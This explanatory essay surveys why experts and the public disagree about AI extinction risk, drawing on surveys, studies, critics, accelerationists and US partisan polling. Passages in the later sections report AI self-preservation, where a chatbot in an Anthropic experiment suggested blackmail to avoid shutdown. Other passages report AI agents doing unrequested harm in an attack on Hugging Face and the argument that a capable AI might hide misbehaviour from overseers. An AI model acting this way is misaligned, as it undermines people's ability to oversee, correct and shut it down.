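One explanation for the split is that many AI researchers have never studied the arguments about catastrophic risk. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship he had attended. About 10% replied (111 people).

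Field asked respondents how well they knew various technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements. The table gives eight of the statements, with the share of all respondents who agreed and each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
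|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
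| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Field sees two worldviews in the answers. People who regard AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that someone can always switch it off and that others exaggerate the danger. They also want AGI sooner. People who regard AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to try to preserve itself, and they want more caution.

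These beliefs are correlated, but the same correlations would appear if most experts were spread out between the two extremes rather than split into two camps. 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

In the table, safety researchers were only slightly more likely than academics to expect AI to develop a drive for self-preservation. The groups differed most on whether people could switch such a system off and how soon it might arrive. These averages need caution because every figure for safety researchers is a whole number divided by seven, so the column probably represents seven people.

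Field asked respondents how well they knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to the study of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. He concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than from disagreement with it.

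Reading about how to supervise very capable systems may make people more worried, since they will probably come across the argument that such a system might hide its misbehaviour, so that nobody would know to switch it off. But people may also read about the subject because they are already worried, as may be the case with instrumental convergence. We can't tell from the survey which came first.

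Field's recruitment makes the problem worse. Safety researchers know the vocabulary from their work, and most chose that work because they were worried. Only about 25 respondents were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% is about four people. None of the seven safety researchers agreed with the statement, since their average response was 1.29. If all seven were familiar with the term, removing them leaves about four out of 18 or 19 who agreed, or just over a fifth. The gap shrinks from 26 points to about 20, with a margin of error of about 21 points. Most of the evidence that familiarity matters outside the safety field could then be due to chance.

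AI Impacts' data also count against Field's explanation. If unfamiliarity caused scepticism, researchers who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines should have given lower estimates than everyone else, but their median was the same. This is only a rough check, because medians hide small differences when people answer in round numbers, and thinking about a subject is different from knowing its technical terms.

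Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts. A sceptic could use Field's reasoning to argue that alarm comes from ignorance of engineering. That inference is as weak as Field's, but together they may explain why each side finds the other uninformed. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, a basic idea in AI safety, and 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a fairly advanced idea in machine learning.

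An experiment could separate the two explanations, and Field included a small one. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings:

- a summary of fears about alignment by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook;
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mainly about other technologies;
- a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*;
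- a news article from WIRED about preventing the malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as the comparison.

Respondents then rated the statements again. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the readings did not differ clearly in their effects. Field takes this as a sign that people's worldviews resist new arguments, but the experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. A comparison between two groups of that size would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation more often than detect it, and few five-minute readings have an effect that large. Randomly offering a term-long course to half of a group of willing researchers would be a much better test.

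### Where the arguments part

In a study revised in September 2026, Koçak and colleagues compared experts' arguments step by step to find out why they disagree. They drew on almost eight years of the Lex Fridman podcast, up to March 2026. They used AI models from three companies to break each guest's opinion into its premises and sort these into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values. The models also filled in premises that speakers left unstated. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

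Among computer scientists, for example, Yann LeCun puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, while Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. LeCun argued that new technologies have always provoked countermeasures. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by hostile AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a decisive lead. Yampolskiy argued that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, while the system keeps modifying itself. Nobody has written such software, and there would be no second attempt after extinction.

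Both men think human extinction would be unacceptable, and they largely agree on what AI can do now. They disagree on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and on whether well-behaved AIs could contain a failure. The history of countermeasures is reassuring if LeCun is right on both points, but otherwise it is weak evidence, because people survived the accidents of every earlier technology and could learn from them.

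Koçak and colleagues then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. The researchers traced each contradiction to the premises that caused it. Of these root disagreements, 40% were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. Facts made up 39% of all premises, about twice their share of the root disagreements. Values played a much larger role in arguments about AI companions. For example, guests who agreed that a chatbot reduces loneliness still disagreed about whether talking to it counts as a relationship.

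The method may miss some conflicts over values. Two people can both abhor extinction and still disagree about whether to accept a 1% chance of it in exchange for cures for cancer, but the host of a technology podcast might never ask them. The guests are also a select group, and motivated reasoning may still influence some of their forecasts.

An earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute took a more direct approach, adversarial collaboration, in which small groups of concerned and sceptical experts spent months working out where they disagreed. Koçak and colleagues report that this project also traced the dispute to forecasts and ideas about cause and effect rather than to morals. This supports the podcast analysis, because months of discussion would have given hidden conflicts over values plenty of time to surface.

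The experts' views hardly converged, even though they share the same values and most of the same facts, probably because the facts that would settle the matter lie in the future. New events don't necessarily bring agreement either, because each side can fit them into its own account. In the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents did serious harm that nobody had asked for, as pessimists had predicted. An optimist can reply that people survived it and can now build defences, which is how LeCun expects things to go.

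### Experts and the public

Experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that Portfolio cites, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar gap between the researchers in their study and the British public, whom the Office for National Statistics surveyed in 2023. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers, but 36% of the public, did not think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives.

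British adults and AI researchers are much closer on what could go wrong, and chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is imprecise because the researchers came from 92 countries, although those based in the United Kingdom gave broadly similar answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report that Pew also found that experts and the public both wanted more regulation.

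A study by Luye Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. The largest group of scientists, 41%, saw a lot of both, compared with 21% of the public. Many scientists are therefore optimistic about AI without thinking it is safe. They expect benefits that most people have yet to see or don't expect to share in.

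The public generally expects AI to advance more slowly than experts do, so its worry does not come from expecting faster progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel, which regularly asks both groups for forecasts, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of cases. Experts thought that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. The experts expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, so people who hear mainly from chief executives will get an exaggerated idea of what experts expect.

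It is harder to tell whether the public or researchers are more afraid of extinction. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. But a "moderate risk" could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another, so the result isn't comparable to the researchers' median of 10%.

Comparing numerical estimates from researchers and the public is useful only if the samples are comparable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The gap is probably mainly because people who attend an event about extinction are more worried about it than most, though the wording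 also differed slightly and more than two years had passed.

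## Communities that dissent from prevailing opinion

Experts are so divided that the prevailing opinion depends on the year and on whose opinions are counted. People who warned that AI could wipe out humanity were on the fringe in 2009. By 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies had joined them in a public statement, and in 2026 the American president called their fear a hoax.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence set up a panel in 2009 to consider whether people might lose control of AI. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the panel's conclusion that the experts were "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were.

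### Whether to defer to experts

Much of the AI safety community developed among futurists on online forums such as LessWrong, which the self-taught AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The community's members had to explain how they could be right about something that most computer scientists ignored. Yudkowsky gave the fullest answer in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*.

He argues that an institution deserves trust on a question if somebody would profit from correcting its mistakes. A trader who notices that the market has mispriced a big company's shares can make a fortune, and her trades correct the price. An amateur who thinks he has spotted such a mistake is therefore almost certainly wrong. The book's opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, contrasts this with the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money. Its governors earned no bonus if the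 economy grew, and nobody else could set the money supply. Investors who saw the mistake couldn't profit from it, because share prices already reflected it. An error worth trillions of dollars could therefore persist in full view, and an amateur could recognise it by reading the right economists.

He raises the same question about research on AI alignment before 2015. Many people were making AI more capable, but almost nobody was working on keeping very capable AI safe. Someone who trusted universities might have inferred that there was no useful work to do. But if universities reward progress on today's systems and not work on a distant danger, academics would have neglected alignment whether or not it mattered, so their neglect is poor evidence that the work wasn't useful.

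Yudkowsky's example of the Bank of Japan in *Inadequate Equilibria* is weaker than it looks. Japan's economy grew by 2.3% after the bank changed course in 2013, but one good year proves little. A reader replied on the forum where he posted the chapter that Japan's output per working-age adult had grown by 1.4% a year between 1992 and 2007, not far behind 2.0% in the United States, and that unemployment had never risen above 5.6%. Nobel laureates had also criticised the bank, so he was siding with some experts against others rather than defying them all. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2017) describes the book as a middle course between excessive respect for institutions and the cynicism of most outsiders, and adds that people who claim to see institutional failures need decent evidence of their own ability.

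Others in the same movement wanted much more deference. Gregory Lewis, one of its firmest advocates of trusting experts, took the opposite side from Habryka in *Trusting experts*, at an effective altruism conference in 2018. The basic argument for deference is about symmetry. Suppose two equally good doctors study the same scan, and one puts the chance of a tumour at 80% and the other at 40%. A patient with no training should settle near 60%, and so should the doctors, because neither has any reason, apart from her own conviction, to think she is the better judge.

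With more experts the argument gets stronger, because their mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose each expert's estimate has a typical error of σ, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average of n estimates is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If experts' errors are independent (correlation ρ = 0), the average of 100 experts' estimates has a tenth of the error of a single expert's estimate. If ρ is 0.5, the average has 71% of a single expert's error, and adding thousands more experts barely reduces it.

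The weight that the academic consensus of 2009 deserved depends on how many researchers had examined the question for themselves. If most had adopted their colleagues' view, the number who agreed added little evidence. The same is true of agreement within the AI safety community, whose members have often read the same essays on the same forums.

Yudkowsky's argument removes one reason for dismissing the danger but gives no reason to believe in it, which his followers can easily forget. Almost any group that rejects expert opinion, including believers in quack medicine, can say that the experts have bad incentives. Anyone who says so also has to explain why their own incentives are better.

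### Money, jobs and the extinction statement

The AI safety community moved into the institutions it criticised. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on grants and non-profit groups that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. People from the movement found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Two of its biggest donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic.

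In a 2024 study of the AI safety community's culture, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues found that online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforced one another, so the community recruited people as it produced knowledge. This makes the growing number of safety researchers harder to interpret, because some of the growth came from new evidence and better AI, and some from donors who paid for the positions.

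Donor funding cannot explain everyone's concern, however. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks.

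The statement was short enough for people with very different views to sign. It included no probability, date or policy proposal, so a signatory might think the chance of extinction was 1% or 50%, and might want a moratorium or only more research. It is good evidence that eminent researchers took the danger seriously, but it reveals little about how great they thought it was.

At the height of the AI safety community's influence, governments responded quickly to its concerns. *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk came up at the White House, in Downing Street and in the European Parliament before the British government held its AI Safety Summit that November. But the editors of *Nature*, one of the world's leading scientific journals, asked people to stop talking about AI doomsday, and The Washington Post quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research.

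The community has since lost some of that influence. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump now call its members "doomers", although OpenAI's chief executive signed the 2023 statement. Safety groups have turned to the public instead. All the videos on the British group ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million.

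Success also created new distrust within the community. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many safety advocates risk being "too cozy" with AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies.

### Yampolskiy's classification of sceptics

By 2021, some safety researchers already saw people who doubted AI risk as the dissenters. Yampolskiy's paper compares these doubters to people who deny climate change and sorts their objections into six categories. The table gives one objection from each category, with his reply.

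| Category | Objections named | Example | Yampolskiy's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities | 5 | Superintelligence is too far away to matter now | Safety research may take even longer |
| Technical | 13 | We can always turn it off | That doesn't work well even with computer viruses |
| AI safety | 5 | Nobody can study safety until superintelligence exists | Researchers have already published many studies |
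| Ethical | 4 | Smarter beings deserve to replace us | Most people reject this |
| Bias | 6 | Most AI researchers are not worried | Surveys suggest otherwise, and facts do not depend on votes |
| Miscellaneous | 2 | Regulation will prevent problems | Laws against hacking and spam have worked badly |

The list is useful partly because it includes people who have almost nothing in common. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible and someone who hopes it will replace humanity both count as sceptics.

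Yampolskiy's account is less useful as an explanation of why people doubt AI risk. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% and is a committed party to the dispute. He writes that an intelligent person can hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. If that were true, continued doubt would be a sign of ignorance or bias, and informed disagreement could not count as evidence against his view.

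His use of expertise has a similar problem. He discounts commentators from outside the field as "non-experts", and AI researchers who don't study safety as "wrong experts". That leaves safety researchers, many of whom entered the field because they were worried, so their agreement is unsurprising. He accuses deniers of contradicting a scientific consensus. But when sceptics claim that most AI researchers agree with them, he replies that majorities do not settle facts, which an outsider could also have told the panel in 2009.

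He regards dismissing the risks of existing AI as denial, but concedes that "scepticism" is a fair word for doubts about superintelligence, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. A longer survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), is less careful. It sorts objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that every objection is a mistake. It also describes denialists as people who think AI's benefits far outweigh its risks, though someone could reach that conclusion after weighing a serious risk.

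### AI ethics researchers

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, mainly distrust the AI companies. Gebru helped to lead Google's research on AI ethics until 2020, when the company objected to a paper that she and Bender had written with others. They argued that large language models absorb prejudice from their training data, use a great deal of energy and produce fluent text that readers mistake for understanding. Gebru says Google then fired her, while Google says she resigned. Many of her colleagues saw her departure as direct evidence of what happens when ethics research conflicts with a company's plans.

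They also distrust the AI safety community. A 2024 article by Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to work on existential risk, traces both the race to build artificial general intelligence and the fear of it to a family of ideas that includes effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority. Gebru and Torres link these ideas to eugenics and argue that the people who promise utopia and those who warn of extinction share an exaggerated view of the technology. On this account, the warnings advertise a company's product, make the company seem the only one fit to handle it, and shift attention from the people who chose to deploy a biased system to an imaginary machine with a will of its own.

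An idea's history cannot prove it false, and Hinton and Bengio became worried independently of effective altruism. But Gebru and Torres's argument gives a reason to ask who benefits from how people describe the danger. One respondent to Field's survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* wrote that the pressing risk was not evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

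*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* objects that wealthy people in the global North treat extinction as the most important risk while ignoring suffering that already exists in poorer countries. It cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya from before large language models were available.

This community's view would be less plausible if companies that warn of extinction also accepted costly, binding rules on present harms, such as mandatory bias audits.

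Some researchers think people don't have to choose between addressing AI's present harms and preventing extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI can make other existential risks worse without becoming superintelligent. For example, AI-generated disinformation might make it harder for governments to cooperate in a nuclear crisis. If so, even someone who cares only about human survival has a reason to work against disinformation.

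### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

The most common complaint against the AI safety community is that its warnings distract people from harms that AI already causes. A committee of the British House of Lords similarly concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out a catastrophe. One participant interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that stories about superintelligence are popular because they are vivid and easy to tell, not because superintelligence poses the greatest risk.

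Some critics complain that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this complaint into causal steps and questions each one. Talk of extinction might increase hype and investment, but ChatGPT could have caused the hype, the investment and the talk. More investment need not reduce attention to present harms either, since those harms can damage a company's brand. The paper gives more weight to the claim that executives who push for self-regulation instead of law could draw attention away from present harms.

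Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of existential risk distract individual people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In one experiment, participants were randomly assigned to read nothing or to read five news headlines with short introductions about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how significant they would be.

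The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings, in points on the scale given. The figures in brackets are p-values, which measure the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as large. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With the usual threshold of 0.05, about three would appear to be confirmed even if none were true, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

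| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI can cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
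| Immediate harm would be significant (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one of the seven figures in the last four rows is negative, which suggests that the headlines did not distract people. In the first study, people who read about extinction became more inclined to think that AI could cause immediate harm, perhaps because an alarming story about AI makes all its dangers more believable.

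The exception came in the second study, where existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of 10, and the adjusted p-value only just missed the threshold. The third study did not reproduce the fall. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a large effect unlikely. But the two results are about 2.5 standard errors apart, so chance is not a very convincing explanation for the difference. Half the second sample was British, and its participants each rated only one immediate harm instead of several; either could have contributed to the difference. Hoes and Gilardi call the results for impact mixed, and another British experiment would be worthwhile.

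We can also learn less about worry from the experiments than some descriptions suggest. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* said that people were "much more worried" about present risks. Participants rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm, but someone can think extinction unlikely and still worry about it. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm as about equal, which is odd if they took "existential" literally.

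The participants were volunteers from a paid survey site who read a few headlines once, so the experiments cannot show what years of news coverage might do. The ratings also let people be concerned about everything at once, but the distraction argument is about scarce attention. A better test would give participants a fixed budget to divide between existing and future harms.

Even a perfect experiment on the public would leave part of the question open, because governments and foundations also have limited time and money. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi, contrasting their result with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

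Events in 2023 give some indication of whether warnings about extinction distract from AI's other harms. At the British summit, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers, which is some evidence that they do. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as severe dangers. In the same week as the summit, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. The order and the pledge don't rule out distraction, because interest in every aspect of AI was growing quickly at the time and we don't know what governments and donors would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

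The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of AI hype, once believed the distraction argument. In 2025 he publicly said he had been wrong about both policy and individual opinion. He pointed to cases since the executive order in which the safety and ethics camps had benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money flowing to the opposing camps has polarised the field, so that policymakers either embrace "AI safety" or reject it, while the technology's effects on civil rights get too little attention. If she is right, a politician may know about present harms and still reject a bill because he associates it with the wrong camp.

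### Technical and economic sceptics

Other critics dispute the premises of the extinction argument. They disagree about regulation and about how capable AI will become, though they are often grouped together.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, expects AI to surpass people eventually but denies that it will seek power. In a post that Yampolskiy quotes, he argued that evolution gave people the desire to control resources and influence others because that desire helped them survive, and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. He thinks it absurd that anyone clever enough to build a robot that would destroy everything in its way to fetch coffee would leave out obvious safeguards. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals would give a machine a reason to keep itself running, because a robot cannot fetch coffee if someone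 switches it off.

In an Anthropic experiment that The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions, a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down, although nobody had programmed it to preserve itself. This is some evidence against LeCun. But Anthropic had constructed the scenario, and chatbots learn from human writing, which is full of characters who fight for their lives. LeCun could reply that the chatbot had copied a human drive, and that a system of a different design would not have that drive. He would find it much harder to explain similar behaviour in a capable system that had never learned from human text.

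Yann LeCun distrusts the motives of companies that ask for regulation. In 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would shut out open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, and Meta was giving its models away, so he had an interest in the outcome too.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is skeptical of current AI and mainly distrusts the companies' claims about progress. He argues that language models predict plausible text without a reliable model of the world, and cites their tendency to invent facts and fail at simple variations of familiar problems. He also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems, and urged the US Senate to create an agency to regulate AI. His skepticism is compatible with regulation, because an unreliable system that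 millions of people depend on may need more supervision than a reliable one. Sustained reliability on unfamiliar problems would be the strongest evidence against his view of language models.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor make a more economic argument, distinguishing what AI can do in a laboratory from what organisations let it do. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, particularly in work where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to notice and correct failures. They distrust AI companies' forecasts. They also distrust numerical estimates of extinction risk, because there is no record of comparable events to base them on.

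Higher test scores would do little to change their minds, because their argument is about adoption. They would have to reconsider if hospitals, banks and armies handed important decisions to AI within a few years. Their argument also depends on people choosing where AI operates, so it is less reassuring about agents that break into other organisations' computers, as in the attack on Hugging Face, because the victims never chose to adopt them.

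### Accelerationists

Accelerationists mostly share the AI safety community's belief that AI will be enormously powerful, but they distrust the people who want to restrain it. Marc Andreessen, an investor whose firm has large holdings in AI companies, argued in a 2023 essay that alarm about AI follows the pattern of "Baptists and bootleggers". The phrase refers to Prohibition in the United States, which Baptists supported because they thought alcohol was wicked, and bootleggers because it let them sell alcohol illegally at high prices. According to Andreessen, sincere believers in AI risk are lending credibility to executives who want regulation to protect their companies from competitors.

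Regulatory capture does happen, but the Baptists could have been right about alcohol even though the bootleggers profited.

Accelerationists also argue that delay kills people, because AI would speed up medicine and make everyone richer. This can be compared directly with the risk of extinction. Suppose that slowing AI down for a year would cost 10 million lives that new treatments would have saved. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than

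10 million / 8 billion = 0.125 percentage points.

Someone who thinks the risk is 10%, and that a year of extra safety research would remove a tenth of it, will find the delay well worthwhile, while someone who thinks the risk is one in a million will find the same delay monstrous. They might also disagree about whether a slowdown would make AI safer, or whether AI would save so many people.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' unfavourable view of the technology. The movement warning of extinction from AI is well funded, as he says, but it is much less clear that its money explains public opinion. The Seismic Foundation, which itself works on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. If the movement's campaign had caused the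 discontent, extinction should rank higher. Sacks's side is also well funded, and he recently set up a political fund of his own.

Some of the movement's opponents also hold it responsible for violence. After someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of extinction. The risk of violence may be a good reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the warnings are true.

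Andreessen complained in 2023 that believers in AI risk offered no testable hypothesis and no way to tell when AI was entering a danger zone. An agreed set of tests that specified in advance which results would count as dangerous would answer that complaint. It would not remove his suspicion of regulators, who would still have to decide what to do when a system failed a test. Rules that burdened the largest companies but not their small competitors would address that suspicion better.

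## How AI became a partisan issue in the United States

Accelerationists gained influence in the White House when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made David Sacks his adviser on AI. The Republican administration adopted a policy of building AI fast and regulating it little, although Republican voters had until recently been more worried about AI than Democrats.

### The parties change places

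According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), the share of Democrats who said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Among Republicans it fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025, by which time the 13-point gap between the parties had disappeared. (Both groups include independents who lean towards the party.)

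Republicans may have warmed to AI because Trump did, and the timing fits reasonably well. Opposition to Trump is a poor explanation for Democrats' growing concern, which rose by 20 points, 15 of them before the end of 2023, when Joe Biden was president.

By the run-up to the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats seemed more worried about AI than Republicans. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, about three-quarters of Democrats, but only about half of Republicans, said that AI was developing too fast. Compared with Pew's figures, this appears to show a reversal, from a Republican lead of 13 points in 2023 to a Democratic lead of about 25 points in 2026.

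But the two pollsters asked different questions. Pew asked how people feel about AI, while AP-NORC asked about the pace of its development, which Trump had publicly refused to slow because he feared that China would get ahead. A Republican who dislikes chatbots might still oppose slowing development for the same reason.

Surveys that repeat the same question are better evidence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, and most of them took part both times. In the first wave, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years. In the second, 41% and 36% did. The margin of error on each gap is about 7 points, so the parties may not have differed by the summer.

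The parties did differ on regulation. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. Majorities in both parties held this view, but the gap of more than 20 points is much too large to be due to chance. The gap did not grow between the waves. The parties might have moved apart before February, or after July, when the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's call for a slowdown were in the news.

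Republicans and Democrats increasingly differ in their opinions of AI companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible companies in America, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X also have better reputations among Republicans, by a growing margin. But in the same poll, 35% of Democrats said that their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans, so The Washington Times goes too far when it concludes that Democrats have almost no favourable view of such companies.

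Anthropic's score differed by only 1 point between the parties, even though Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered federal agencies earlier in the year to stop using its products. They gave the order because the company would not allow its products to be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. If people simply took their leader's side, Republicans should have rated Anthropic much lower than Democrats did. The dispute may have cancelled out the advantage AI companies now have among Republicans, or most people may not have followed it. Anthropic was new to the ranking in 2026, so there is no earlier score to compare.

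### What divides the parties and what does not

The table lists questions from these surveys by the size of the gap between the parties. Two of the questions, about political leaders and governments, are explained further below.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for medical research | 57% | 57% | 0 | Annenberg, spring 2026 |
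| More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | 1 | Pew, June 2025 |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41% | 36% | 5 | Annenberg, summer 2026 |
| AI will be bad for privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 | Annenberg, summer 2026 |
| AI will be bad for children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 | Annenberg, summer 2026 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 69% | 54% | 15 | Annenberg, summer 2026 |
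| AI will be bad for jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 | Annenberg, summer 2026 |
| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% | 18 | Pew, March 2025 |
| AI will be bad for the environment | 58% | 37% | 21 | Annenberg, summer 2026 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 | Annenberg, summer 2026 |
| AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 | AP-NORC, autumn 2026 |
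| Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump | 73% | 8% | 65 | Annenberg, spring 2026 |

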